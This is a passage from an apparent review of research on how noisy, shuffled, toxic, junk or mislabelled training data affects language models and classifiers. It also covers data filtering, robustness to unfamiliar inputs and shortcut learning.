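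To explain the result, Ru and colleagues assume that no opening of a noise sequence could also be the opening of a clean one. In the mixture formula, w(x) is then 1 for every clean context, so the noise is a pure covariate shift. Random tokens also contain very little to learn, because once a model can distinguish them from clean text, its best prediction for each token is that token's overall frequency.

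The paper also warns that noise can harm later uses of a model even if the loss looks fine, but its results support this only in one case. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal representations, for tasks such as judging film reviews, averaged 71.2% accuracy for the clean model and between 71.1% and 71.3% for the models with 1%, 5% and 20% noise. Accuracy fell to 69.8% only when the noise came from a narrow band of the vocabulary, and this drop disappeared with a slightly more powerful classifier.

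More surprisingly, Mohri and colleagues found that after about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model had a lower loss with shuffled pages added than with the pool alone. This held for every amount except the largest, eight shuffled pages for every ordinary one. That run had not caught up when they stopped it at 100 billion tokens, but they expect that it would with more training, because its loss was still falling.

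The shuffled pages came from Common Crawl pages outside the pool, so they added new information about which words occur together. A shuffled page about France still has "France" and "Paris" near each other. The gain therefore shows that large models can extract something useful from badly damaged text, not just ignore it. Measuring the damage from shuffling alone would require adding shuffled copies of the pool's own pages, which contain no new words.

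In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa models only on text with the words shuffled within each sentence. RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one, and the text came from books and Wikipedia articles. After fine-tuning on normal text, these models scored on average only 3.3 percentage points below models pretrained on the original sentences. Even on a paraphrase-recognition test designed to depend on word order, they scored 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the models pretrained on the original sentences.

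When Sinha and colleagues instead drew every word at random from the whole collection, the gap grew to 18 points. This kept word frequencies the same but changed which words shared a sentence, so most of the benefit came from words appearing together in sentences. The comparison with next-word prediction is loose because fine-tuning gave the models a chance to learn normal word order before the test.

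Shuffled text appears more harmful when it replaces ordinary text. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models on mixtures with different shares of shuffled documents, keeping the number of tokens fixed and repeating none. Models trained on cleaner mixtures generally had a lower loss, even on test mixtures with more shuffled documents than they had seen in training. The exception was models trained on no shuffled documents, which hadn't learned to handle them. The researchers attribute the advantage of cleaner data to faster learning, and scaling laws fitted to their results predict that this advantage will shrink as the training set grows. The results therefore don't conflict with the gains that Mohri and colleagues saw when they added shuffled text and trained for much longer.

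### The first token of a document

Adding two shuffled pages for every ordinary one lowered the loss on ordinary documents, but Mohri and colleagues found that this advantage shrank as they measured the loss on shorter opening segments. It vanished at the first token, where the context is empty.

The size of the effect depends on how differently the two kinds of page begin. If 3% of ordinary pages and 0.1% of shuffled pages begin with "Home", the best prediction for the mixture is (3% + 0.1% + 0.1%)/3, or about 1.07%. The loss on an ordinary page that begins with "Home" is then 1.03 nats higher than it would be without the shuffled pages. The researchers don't expect larger models to remove the effect.

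They consider the harm unimportant in practice, since people rarely use a language model to guess the first word of a page. It matters more for the hypothesis, because the shuffled pages improve predictions in the middle of a document, where the context identifies them, but stop being useful at the start, where it can't. The experiment therefore tests both covariate shift and conditional shift with the same model and training data, and the results differ in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

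Still, a scrambled first word is a very mild kind of wrong answer, because the wrong words are spread over thousands of alternatives and only one token per document is affected. None of the junk that Mohri and colleagues added was fluent text that made false claims.

### Toxic text

Insults and slurs are closer to fluent falsehoods than random words are, because hostile and polite writers often begin their sentences the same way. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up 0 to 25% of the training data, which ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens in total. Because the amount of clean text stayed constant, any harm had to come from the added posts.

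Moderate amounts of 4chan data didn't harm the models' general ability. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose slightly, and the log loss on ordinary web text was 2.62 with 10% 4chan posts and 2.60 without them. The models also became better at recognising toxic text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, had found that removing toxic pages made their model less likely to write toxic text but worse at identifying it.

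The models did write more toxic text. On one set of prompts, an automatic toxicity rating of their continuations, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 41 with no 4chan posts in the training data to 50 with 10%. On another set it rose from 31 to 46. Conditional shift should have this effect, because the training text contained more hostile continuations and the models reproduced them more often on the same prompts. The average loss on web text hardly changed, so anyone who measured only that loss would have concluded that the forum posts were harmless.

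Li and colleagues then located directions for toxicity in the models' internal activations, and shifted the activations away from them while the models wrote. At the weakest setting, the toxicity rating on the first set of prompts fell to 16 for the model trained on 10% 4chan posts but only to 36 for the clean model, at nearly the same log loss. Their explanation is that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so an intervention can target it without disturbing much else. The benefit began to shrink when the share of 4chan posts rose above 10%.

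The same approach would probably not work for false facts. Toxicity is a property of style that many sentences share, and a model can represent it as a single direction. Nothing in the style of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" shows that it is false.

### Junk that resembles useful text

The strongest evidence against robustness to covariate shift comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who measured how much factual information a model stores in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Because they chose these details at random, they could calculate how many bits a model must store to reproduce them. A model trained on each fact 1,000 times, in varied wording, stored about 2 bits per parameter, while one trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1.

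They then mixed the useful biographies with junk, which made up seven eighths of the training tokens. The junk consisted of biographies in the same format, but about a population of 100 million other people, so large that most of them never appeared. Training ran eight times longer than before, so each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model stored only a twentieth as much of the useful information. For a model with 100 million parameters, that means about 5 million bits instead of 100 million.

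The junk did harm even though adding it was an almost pure covariate shift. It described different people, so it almost never contradicted a useful biography, and the name at the start of each sentence identified which facts applied. The junk also did not displace useful text, because the model saw the useful biographies the same number of times with or without it.

More training repaired most of the damage. With 300 exposures to each useful fact, the model trained on junk stored 3 times less than the junk-free model did after 100 exposures. The factor fell to 1.5 with 600 exposures and 1.3 with 1,000. These figures understate the loss, because a junk-free model stores about twice as much after 1,000 exposures as after 100. When both models get 1,000 exposures, the one trained on junk stores about 2.6 times less.

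When seven eighths of the tokens were junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the model learned the useful facts as well as it had without the junk. It could memorise the facts about those people quickly and then had nothing more to learn from them. When the junk described 100 million people, every biography contained new facts, and nothing marked them as less worth storing than the useful ones.

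Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed that the difficulty was telling useful text from junk by placing a special token at the start of every useful biography. With 100 exposures, this cut the loss of stored information from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With 300 exposures, the model matched one trained without junk on 100 exposures. The model was not told what the token meant, but learned in training that the facts after it would be repeated. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend adding a domain name, such as wikipedia.org, to every web page for the same reason. They didn't test real domain names, which are less reliable markers because one site can hold both useful and useless pages.

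Mohri and colleagues saw much less harm because their junk was easy to recognise and their large models read the useful text many times. They also measured the average loss, in which rarely mentioned facts count for little, so a model could do well on their test and still have failed to store thousands of birthplaces. In both sets of results, the harm fades with training. Mohri and colleagues regard the synthetic result as consistent with their own finding that a model must be large enough.

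The harm also differs from the one in the Copenhagen example. Training on junk text about millions of people kept the model from learning some facts, but it didn't teach the model false ones. The facts at risk are obscure ones. Junk text would hardly affect whether a model learns the capital of a large country, which appears far more than 1,000 times in web training data.

### How much compute the unfiltered pool needs

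A pool of 670 million tokens is tiny compared with the training data of commercial models. To test whether the result holds for larger pools, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between the raw pool and RefinedWeb with pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each combination, they found the crossing point, which is the amount of training a model needs on the raw pool to beat the best result of an equally large model trained on RefinedWeb.

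A model with a billion parameters overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch on the pool of 670 million tokens, three epochs on the pool of 2 billion and ten on the pool of 10 billion. That is roughly 0.7 billion, 6 billion and 100 billion training tokens, so a pool 15 times larger needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models overtook RefinedWeb sooner. The model with 80 million parameters did so on the smallest pool but, according to the fitted curves, never would have on the largest. After 100 epochs or more the loss can start to rise again, so a model that has not overtaken RefinedWeb by then may never do so.

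The researchers used these measurements to estimate how much compute it would take for all 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl to beat RefinedWeb. They counted compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, the usual approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in training. They made one estimate with the training length fixed at 600 tokens per parameter and another with it fixed at four epochs. Both gave about 10³⁰ operations.

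The two estimates agree on compute but describe very different models. At 10³⁰ operations, 600 tokens per parameter implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes through the pool, while four epochs implies about 170 trillion parameters. The paper puts the largest training runs at around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a two-thousandth of the requirement, and cites a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

The projection is also fragile because it extends a straight line through a few measured points to a pool 24,000 times larger than the largest one in the experiments. It covers only RefinedWeb, so it doesn't predict when raw text would overtake DCLM-Baseline or a better filter.

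### Filters at realistic compute

Filtering improves models when compute is scarcer than text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the project that produced the DCLM-Baseline dataset, ran 416 experiments with different training sets and found that using a classifier to choose pages was key to building a good one. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, beat Llama 2 7B by 5 percentage points on MMLU with a seventh of the compute.

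This doesn't refute the hypothesis. A developer who can train on only a small part of the web should choose the most useful part, even if the rest would do no harm. We can test whether the rest is harmless when the good text runs out and the developer must either repeat it or add worse text.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found that filtered data can lose its advantage over unfiltered data as training continues. They trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs and on the 10% of it kept by a popular filter. After 128 million training samples, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tasks. After about 450 million samples, that model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, and the model trained on the unfiltered pool scored higher.

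They model the error as a·n^b + d, where n is the number of samples seen, d is the error that no amount of data removes, and b is a negative number that measures how useful the data is. Each repetition of a sample brings b closer to zero, halving it after a fixed number of repetitions. Good data starts with a more negative b, but a small dataset has to be repeated sooner, which weakens this advantage. The best filter therefore depends on the training budget and becomes looser as the budget grows.

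*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering a language model's training data well can still help when the filtered data is repeated a fair number of times. Ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline gave better results than one epoch of RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger and contains it, but only with a higher weight decay. A model with 12.6 billion parameters, trained for ten epochs on 252 billion tokens in total, averaged 0.489 across 22 tasks with the standard weight decay and 0.523 with double that. Training on DCLM-Baseline without repetition gave 0.550.

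The larger dataset had only one pass in this comparison, whereas Mohri and colleagues let both datasets repeat for as long as it helped, which may explain why the two results look opposite. Fang and colleagues expect that when data is much scarcer than compute, a few passes through RefinedWeb would instead beat many passes through DCLM-Baseline.

The choice of measure may matter as much as the budget. Nait Saada and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a small collection of good documents from ordinary web pages, then kept the pages that scored highest. Stricter filtering generally raised their models' scores on school science questions, but it often worsened the log loss on the good documents, sometimes making it worse than with no filter.

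The reason is that the classifier scores a page by how much more common such pages are among the good documents than on the web, so it favours pages that look unlike the web. Good documents written in an ordinary style score poorly, and a model trained on the filtered pages becomes worse at predicting those documents. Since Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on log loss, their comparison may understate how much a strict filter helps on exam questions. Their multiple-choice results agree with the log-loss results, but the tests were small and the scores noisy.

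In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Leo Gao reported that aggressively filtering Common Crawl with a quality classifier lowered a GPT-like model's performance on a wide range of tasks. He suspected that the classifier's score is only a rough measure of quality, and that selecting too hard for it removes useful text.

Developers still filter their pretraining data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using hand-written rules, quality classifiers and duplicate removal. One rule discards samples with fewer than 82 different tokens, because this repetitive text caused sudden periodic drops in the training loss. To waste less data, *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) looks for useful documents in web text that ordinary quality scores rank low, by combining labels such as educational level, depth of reasoning and how long the information stays relevant. It compares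 filters in short training runs and reports that their ranking stayed the same in longer ones. In the experiments of Mohri and colleagues, the ranking reversed once models had repeated their data for long enough.

Better training methods could postpone that reversal. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reviews ways to use spare compute once natural text runs out, and notes that strong regularisation and ensembles (groups of models whose predictions are combined) keep improving results on a small dataset well after ordinary training begins to overfit. Mohri and colleagues tuned the weight decay but varied little else in the training method. A better method could therefore reduce the lowest loss they report for each dataset, probably most for small filtered datasets.

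## Tests of trained models on unfamiliar inputs

Mohri and colleagues studied the effect of adding training text, not how a trained model handles questions unlike its training data. The two problems are related because both depend on which contexts a model treats as similar.

### True and false statements in unusual wording

A model that knows a fact should recognise it in any wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, a study from Meta's FAIR laboratory and the University of Zurich, tested this on true and false statements from four question sets. They altered the statements in five ways:

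- one to five typing errors
- stray punctuation marks, as often as every five characters
- unusual word order, in the manner of Yoda from *Star Wars*
- translation into French or Spanish
- negation, which makes a true statement false and a false one true

For each version, they trained new probes, which are small classifiers that try to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activations. Because each altered version had its own probes, a low score suggests that the model itself no longer clearly separated true from false. They also asked each model directly whether the statements were correct.

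The score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement is rated above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The researchers measured unfamiliarity by the model's perplexity, the exponential of its average log loss per token, and fitted a line to AUC against perplexity. A slope of zero means the AUC does not change as wording becomes less familiar, and a more negative slope means it falls faster.

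With Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, but the AUC fell as the wording became stranger. The table gives the slopes for all ten models, using the small neural network as the probe.

| Model | Probe, simple statements | Probe, MMLU exam questions | Model's own verdict, simple statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | +0.29 | −0.08 |
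| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | +0.08 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −1.30 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −1.45 | −0.40 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.49 | −0.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −1.66 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 | −0.70 |

The largest model had the steepest slopes in the probe columns. Part of this may come from measuring the slope against perplexity, because larger models usually have lower perplexity on the same text, so an equal fall in AUC gives a steeper line. When asked directly, the 70B model was more robust than the 8B one. Its answers, which are what the hypothesis is about, held up better than its internal activations would suggest.

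A flat slope isn't always evidence of robustness. Llama 3.2 1B started at an AUC of only 0.59, so it had little room to fall. The linear probes for the Gemma models had slopes of almost exactly zero on most of the question sets, but this would also happen if those probes had never found a useful signal.

Haller and colleagues also found that topics with more familiar wording were not more robust, and concluded that more training text may not help. US history had low perplexity but a slope of −1.80, while electrical engineering had higher perplexity and a slope of −0.20. However, the history questions were more than ten times as long, and the engineering questions started at an AUC of 0.64. The comparison is also between topics, and more clean text about history would not make typing errors more familiar.

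More natural rewording reduced performance less in a later study. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) rewrote 500 medical exam questions as textbook prose, patients' questions, clinical shorthand and internet slang. They trained a probe on the textbook versions and applied it to the others. Averaged over four models, the AUC fell by 0.095 from 0.775, losing about a third of its margin over guessing. Changing the medical specialty lowered the AUC by only 0.03, but switching to another collection of medical exam questions lowered it by 0.21.

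That larger drop does not necessarily mean that the models knew less about the second collection. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that probes trained separately on each dataset still work well, so the information is still present but its relation to the activations changes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a better result, an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, but its rewordings only added openings such as "Simply put", which is a very mild shift.

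### Answers taken from the sentence pattern

Models can also fail by treating different questions as the same. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech.

To study this, they built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia, covering 17 relations such as a place's country or a book's genre. Each relation had its own grammatical pattern, so the pattern always revealed the subject area. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these sentences, then tested them with each relation's own pattern and with patterns from other subject areas. The 13B model's accuracies were as follows.

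| Wording of the test sentence | Own pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the training wording, accuracy also fell from 0.93 to 0.42 in the 1B model and from 0.92 to 0.51 in the 7B model, so larger size did not prevent the drop. The antonym results are the clearest sign of a shortcut, because antonyms reverse the meaning of the sentence, yet the 13B model gave the original answer as often as it did with synonyms. Random words usually stopped the model from giving the original answer, though not in the Paris example.

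Testing with the borrowed patterns is less fair. The researchers deliberately kept every sentence vague, writing only that one thing is associated with another. Apart from the name in the sentence, the pattern was the only clue to whether the answer should be a country or a genre. A model that used this clue was following its training data correctly, and the test then made the clue misleading.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in models they had not trained themselves. They asked GPT-4o to classify the sentiment of tweets, using familiar instructions reworded with synonyms, and its accuracy was 0.69 with some patterns and 0.36 with others. But they had sorted the patterns by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording, so some gap was likely from the start. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on those instructions. This is less of a concern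 for OLMo 2 7B, whose accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.48, because its training data is public.

### Older tests of new domains

Shortcuts were a familiar problem before current chatbots. For *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues collected 101 pairings of a training set with a different test set from papers published between 2020 and 2022. They fine-tuned 19 models on the training sets, ranging in size from 60 million to 13 billion parameters.

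In 14 pairings, at least one model scored over 90% on ordinary test questions and lost no more than 3 percentage points on the new domain. The researchers concluded that these pairings were no longer useful for studying robustness. Sentiment classifiers were especially robust, while models for checking claims and recognising paraphrases usually were not.

The worst results came from test sets designed to defeat shortcuts. On PAWS-QQP, where two questions can share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, the best of the otherwise accurate models scored 50.9%, some 42 points below its ordinary score. Larger models generally did better on tests of basic skills, but the gains levelled off. Better training data also seemed to help, since a model trained on a higher-quality collection of sentence pairs avoided several failures that affected models trained on older collections.

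Most of these models were fine-tuned for one task on one dataset, a setting where training rewards shortcuts most. A general-purpose model is trained on many more kinds of sentence, so its failures should be less severe.

### Rewording and new languages in recent models

Trained language models are mostly robust to unfamiliar inputs. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind.

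| Model | Typing errors and other changes to words | Extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions did little harm to any of these models except GPT-5. This result may overstate the models' robustness, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and could have made the questions more conventional. The typing errors were unusually heavy, as each word had a 50% chance of being altered. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but barely more robust. Its average loss from three changes to words fell from 2.79 points to 2.38.

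Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, classify their rewordings of test inputs as covariate shifts. They counted how often a rewording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. For GPT-5, such changes averaged 1.6% on school mathematics problems but 8.8% on tests of following instructions. Rewriting the mathematics problems in Singaporean English affected 1% of GPT-5's answers. For Llama 3.1, the average on mathematics fell from 10.8% at 8 billion parameters to 4.2% at 70 billion, then rose to 5.5% at 405 billion.

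Negation caused more problems, affecting 7% of GPT-5's mathematics answers and 23% of its results on instructions. But many of these negations changed the right answer, so a model that repeats the original answer has missed a real difference in meaning, much as the OLMo models did with antonyms.

Changing the programming language can have far larger effects. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, but scores in five obscure languages ranged from 0 to 11%. The low scores probably reflect more than a lack of training text, since some of these languages are deliberately awkward. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and even a programmer who knows it well would find the same problem harder than in Python.

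The evidence from Haller and colleagues on human languages is less dramatic but harder to explain by unfamiliarity. Translating statements into French or Spanish hardly raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B, but it weakened the separation between true and false statements more than other changes with similar perplexity did. A model can evidently predict a sentence easily without connecting it to what it learned in English.

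### Whether the failures count against the hypothesis

None of these studies compared a model pretrained with a body of extra text to one pretrained without it, so none tests the hypothesis directly. The failures contradict the broad claim that language models resist covariate shift, but they are weak evidence against the narrower claim about adding text to pretraining.

Tests on unfamiliar inputs bear on the narrower claim because both depend on how similar the model treats different contexts as being. If a model fails to connect two wordings of the same fact, it will answer oddly worded questions badly. The same failure would limit the harm from oddly worded falsehoods in the training data, because they would have little influence on its answers to ordinary questions. A model could therefore be somewhat brittle at test time and still be robust to strange training text.

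The results of Shaib and colleagues are more worrying for the hypothesis, because they suggest that models can treat sentences as similar when only the grammar matches. If this also happened in pretraining, a large body of accurate text about books could worsen a model's answers to questions about countries, which would be harm from pure covariate shift. This seems less likely on the web, where people express each relation in many ways and no single grammatical pattern identifies the topic.

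A shortcut of this kind gives the model a wrong p(y|x), even when every answer in the training data is right. Suppose all the training questions beginning with "Where" ask for a country. A model that names a country after every "Where" makes no errors in training, and its log loss can be as low as that of a model that understands the questions. The two models differ only on new inputs, such as "Where in Paris can I buy a croissant?" The mixture formula gives no guarantee for such inputs, because it applies only to contexts that occur in the training text.

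More varied training text can remove the shortcut. If one training question in a hundred breaks the pattern, and the shortcut gives the right answer to that question a probability of 0.01, the shortcut adds an average of 0.046 nats per question to the training loss. Training then favours a model that uses the whole question. This is a reason to keep some of the pages that quality filters remove, since slang, typing errors and foreign languages in a user's question are less unfamiliar to a model that was trained on them.

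Wide training data also makes robustness harder to measure, because a test that looks new may not be new to the model. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the data used for the later training stages of Olmo 3 for items that match test questions in content but not in wording, which the usual checks for leaked test questions miss. When they fine-tuned models on such items, scores also rose on other questions from the same test, but not on related tests. Some apparent robustness to new questions may therefore come from training on close equivalents.

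## Experiments that train models from scratch on wrong answers

The other half of the hypothesis is that training text harms a model when it gives wrong answers to the test questions. According to the mixture formula, random errors lower the probability of the right answer but rarely change the greedy answer, while a single repeated wrong answer becomes the greedy answer once it appears more often than the right one. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by training new models on data with known errors, starting with image classifiers.

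### Wrong labels in image classification

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. A standard network learned all the random labels, but it classified only 9.78% of new photographs correctly, no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network classified between 86 and 89% correctly. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a network memorised 95.2% of a million random labels. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

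In those experiments, each wrong label replaced a right one. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) kept all the right labels and added wrong ones, and the results were much better. A network for recognising handwritten digits scored 91% with 100 random labels for every correct one, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 85% with 10. On ImageNet, with 5 random labels for every correct one, the right category was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

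The mixture formula explains how a network can learn digits from such bad data. A tenth of the random labels are right by chance, so of every 101 labels for a given digit, 11 are right and each of the nine wrong labels appears 10 times. The right label is still the most common, so the greedy answer is correct. But an ideal model would give the right label a probability of only 11%, for a log loss of 2.22, barely better than the 2.30 from guessing uniformly.

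Random errors also increase the amount of correct data a network needs. Networks needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Rolnick and colleagues explain that the random labels push the parameters in directions that roughly cancel, which leaves only a weak signal from the correct ones. A language model may therefore not learn a fact that appears three times on the web, even if the errors about it are random.

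They also tested errors that favour particular wrong labels. With 20 wrong labels per correct one, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform errors until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one, which is where the formula predicts a threshold. They did not test what happens when a wrong label becomes more common than the right one, as in the Copenhagen example.

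One of their experiments comes close to testing both halves of the hypothesis on images. They added randomly labelled pictures from three sources to the CIFAR-10 training set. Pictures from CIFAR-10 itself did the most harm, because they attached wrong labels to the kind of picture used in the test. Pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other categories, did about half as much harm. Images of white noise did no harm, however many they added, although the labels were just as random. No test photograph looks like white noise, so these examples changed only the distribution of inputs.

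*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of the result for uniform errors. With K possible labels, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, provided that the probability of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K. This limit is 50% with two classes and 90% with ten, and it would be 99.998% for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens if it applied there. The theorem requires the errors to be equally likely to take any wrong value, so it doesn't cover a thousand pages that all give the same wrong answer, Copenhagen.

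### Random errors in text

In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model to predict web text after replacing some of the target tokens with random ones. When half the targets were random and the total number of correct targets was unchanged, the log loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, a result they describe as remarkable resilience.

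The mixture formula predicts almost exactly this increase. If half the targets are random, an ideal model gives each correct continuation about half the probability it would have had, which adds log 2, or 0.69, to the loss. The actual increase was 0.72, so by this measure the model did not filter out the errors at all. But its greedy answers should have changed very little, because the lost probability was spread over some 50,000 tokens. Training was also less stable, and Peng and Jin had to use batches twelve times larger.

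Wrong labels harmed their image generators more than their classifiers, because a generator samples instead of choosing the most probable answer. They trained generators to draw a picture for a given CIFAR-10 category, then used a separate classifier to check the pictures. With correct labels, 94.1% of the pictures matched the requested category. With one wrong label for every correct one, 40.6% did. Half the training pictures labelled "cat" were then of something else, so even a generator that reproduced its training data perfectly would draw a cat only half the time. Halving 94.1% gives 47%, which accounts for most of the drop. A classifier trained on the same proportion of wrong labels still scored 85.4%, down from 95.3%, because it only needs the right category to be the most likely one.

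Peng and Jin attribute the contrast to how much information each kind of model receives as input. Their best evidence comes from translation and summarisation models, whose wrong training outputs came from a partly trained model. When half the outputs were wrong, the loss rose by 31.5% in translation but by only 17.9% in summarisation, where the source texts are much longer. However, these are only two tasks, and they differ in more than length. For the image models, the difference between sampling and choosing the most probable answer is a simpler explanation.

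Lowering a language model's temperature after training makes its probable answers more probable, until at zero it always gives its most probable answer. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model trained on a single expert who sometimes answers at random can outperform that expert if the temperature is low enough. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that with several experts this works only if their errors are uncorrelated.

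### Right answers that a network can work out

If a subject follows a rule, a network can also learn the right answer to one question from the answers to other questions. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks to add numbers from 0 to 112, with totals wrapping around to 0 after 112. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible sums, and up to 80% of those had random wrong answers.

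Large networks memorised the wrong answers, and at the highest error rate they also did badly on new sums. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect. The networks had learned addition, but the memorised errors had hidden it. Among networks large enough to memorise everything, bigger ones generalised better.

Earlier work found similar behaviour. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), large networks memorised wrong answers to some sums and still answered new sums almost perfectly. Some networks gave the right answer even to sums whose training answers were wrong. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that transformer language models still compute the right answers internally after memorising wrong ones.

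These results are hard to apply to capitals. Learning that 40 + 50 is 90 helps with 41 + 50, but learning the capital of Italy doesn't help with the capital of France. The closest equivalent for capitals is indirect evidence, such as news reports that place the French government in Paris.

### Mathematical problems solved both ways

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compared random and consistent errors. The training text consisted of 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the errors were random, and in the other they followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

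The main measure is the share of probability that the correct solution holds against every wrong solution the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …]

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%, however many kinds of error there are. The table also reports the usual pairwise test, which measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one particular wrong solution.

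| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: pairwise test | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the wrong answers followed a consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct solutions overall. The models chose the correct solution in slightly under 50% of cases, mainly because the false solutions were shorter, and shorter text tends to have a higher probability. When the solutions were of equal length, the share ranged from 46.7 to 49.3%, very close to the even split that the mixture formula predicts when true and false answers are equally common.

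Against random errors, the correct solution had a modest advantage at 86 million parameters. A second set of problems gave almost the same result, 59.4%. This is nine points more than the frequencies alone would give, probably because the other problems teach the model the correct rule. Smaller models give some probability to solutions that never appeared in training, and summing over all possible errors counts this against the correct answer, so their low shares don't mean that they favoured errors. In a related test with no errors in the training text, a 3.5-million-parameter model scored 64.1%, while the 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%.

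The pairwise test exaggerates the correct solution's advantage because it compares that solution with only one wrong one. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong solutions and a model hasn't learned which of them appeared in its training data. If it assigns 50% probability to the correct solution and divides the rest equally, each wrong solution gets about 4%. The correct solution then wins every comparison, even though the wrong solutions together are just as probable. At 86 million parameters, the pairwise score was 37 points above chance, but the correct solution's share of the probability was only 9 points above chance. Studies that report only pairwise scores may therefore overstate how much models favour correct solutions when the errors can take many forms.

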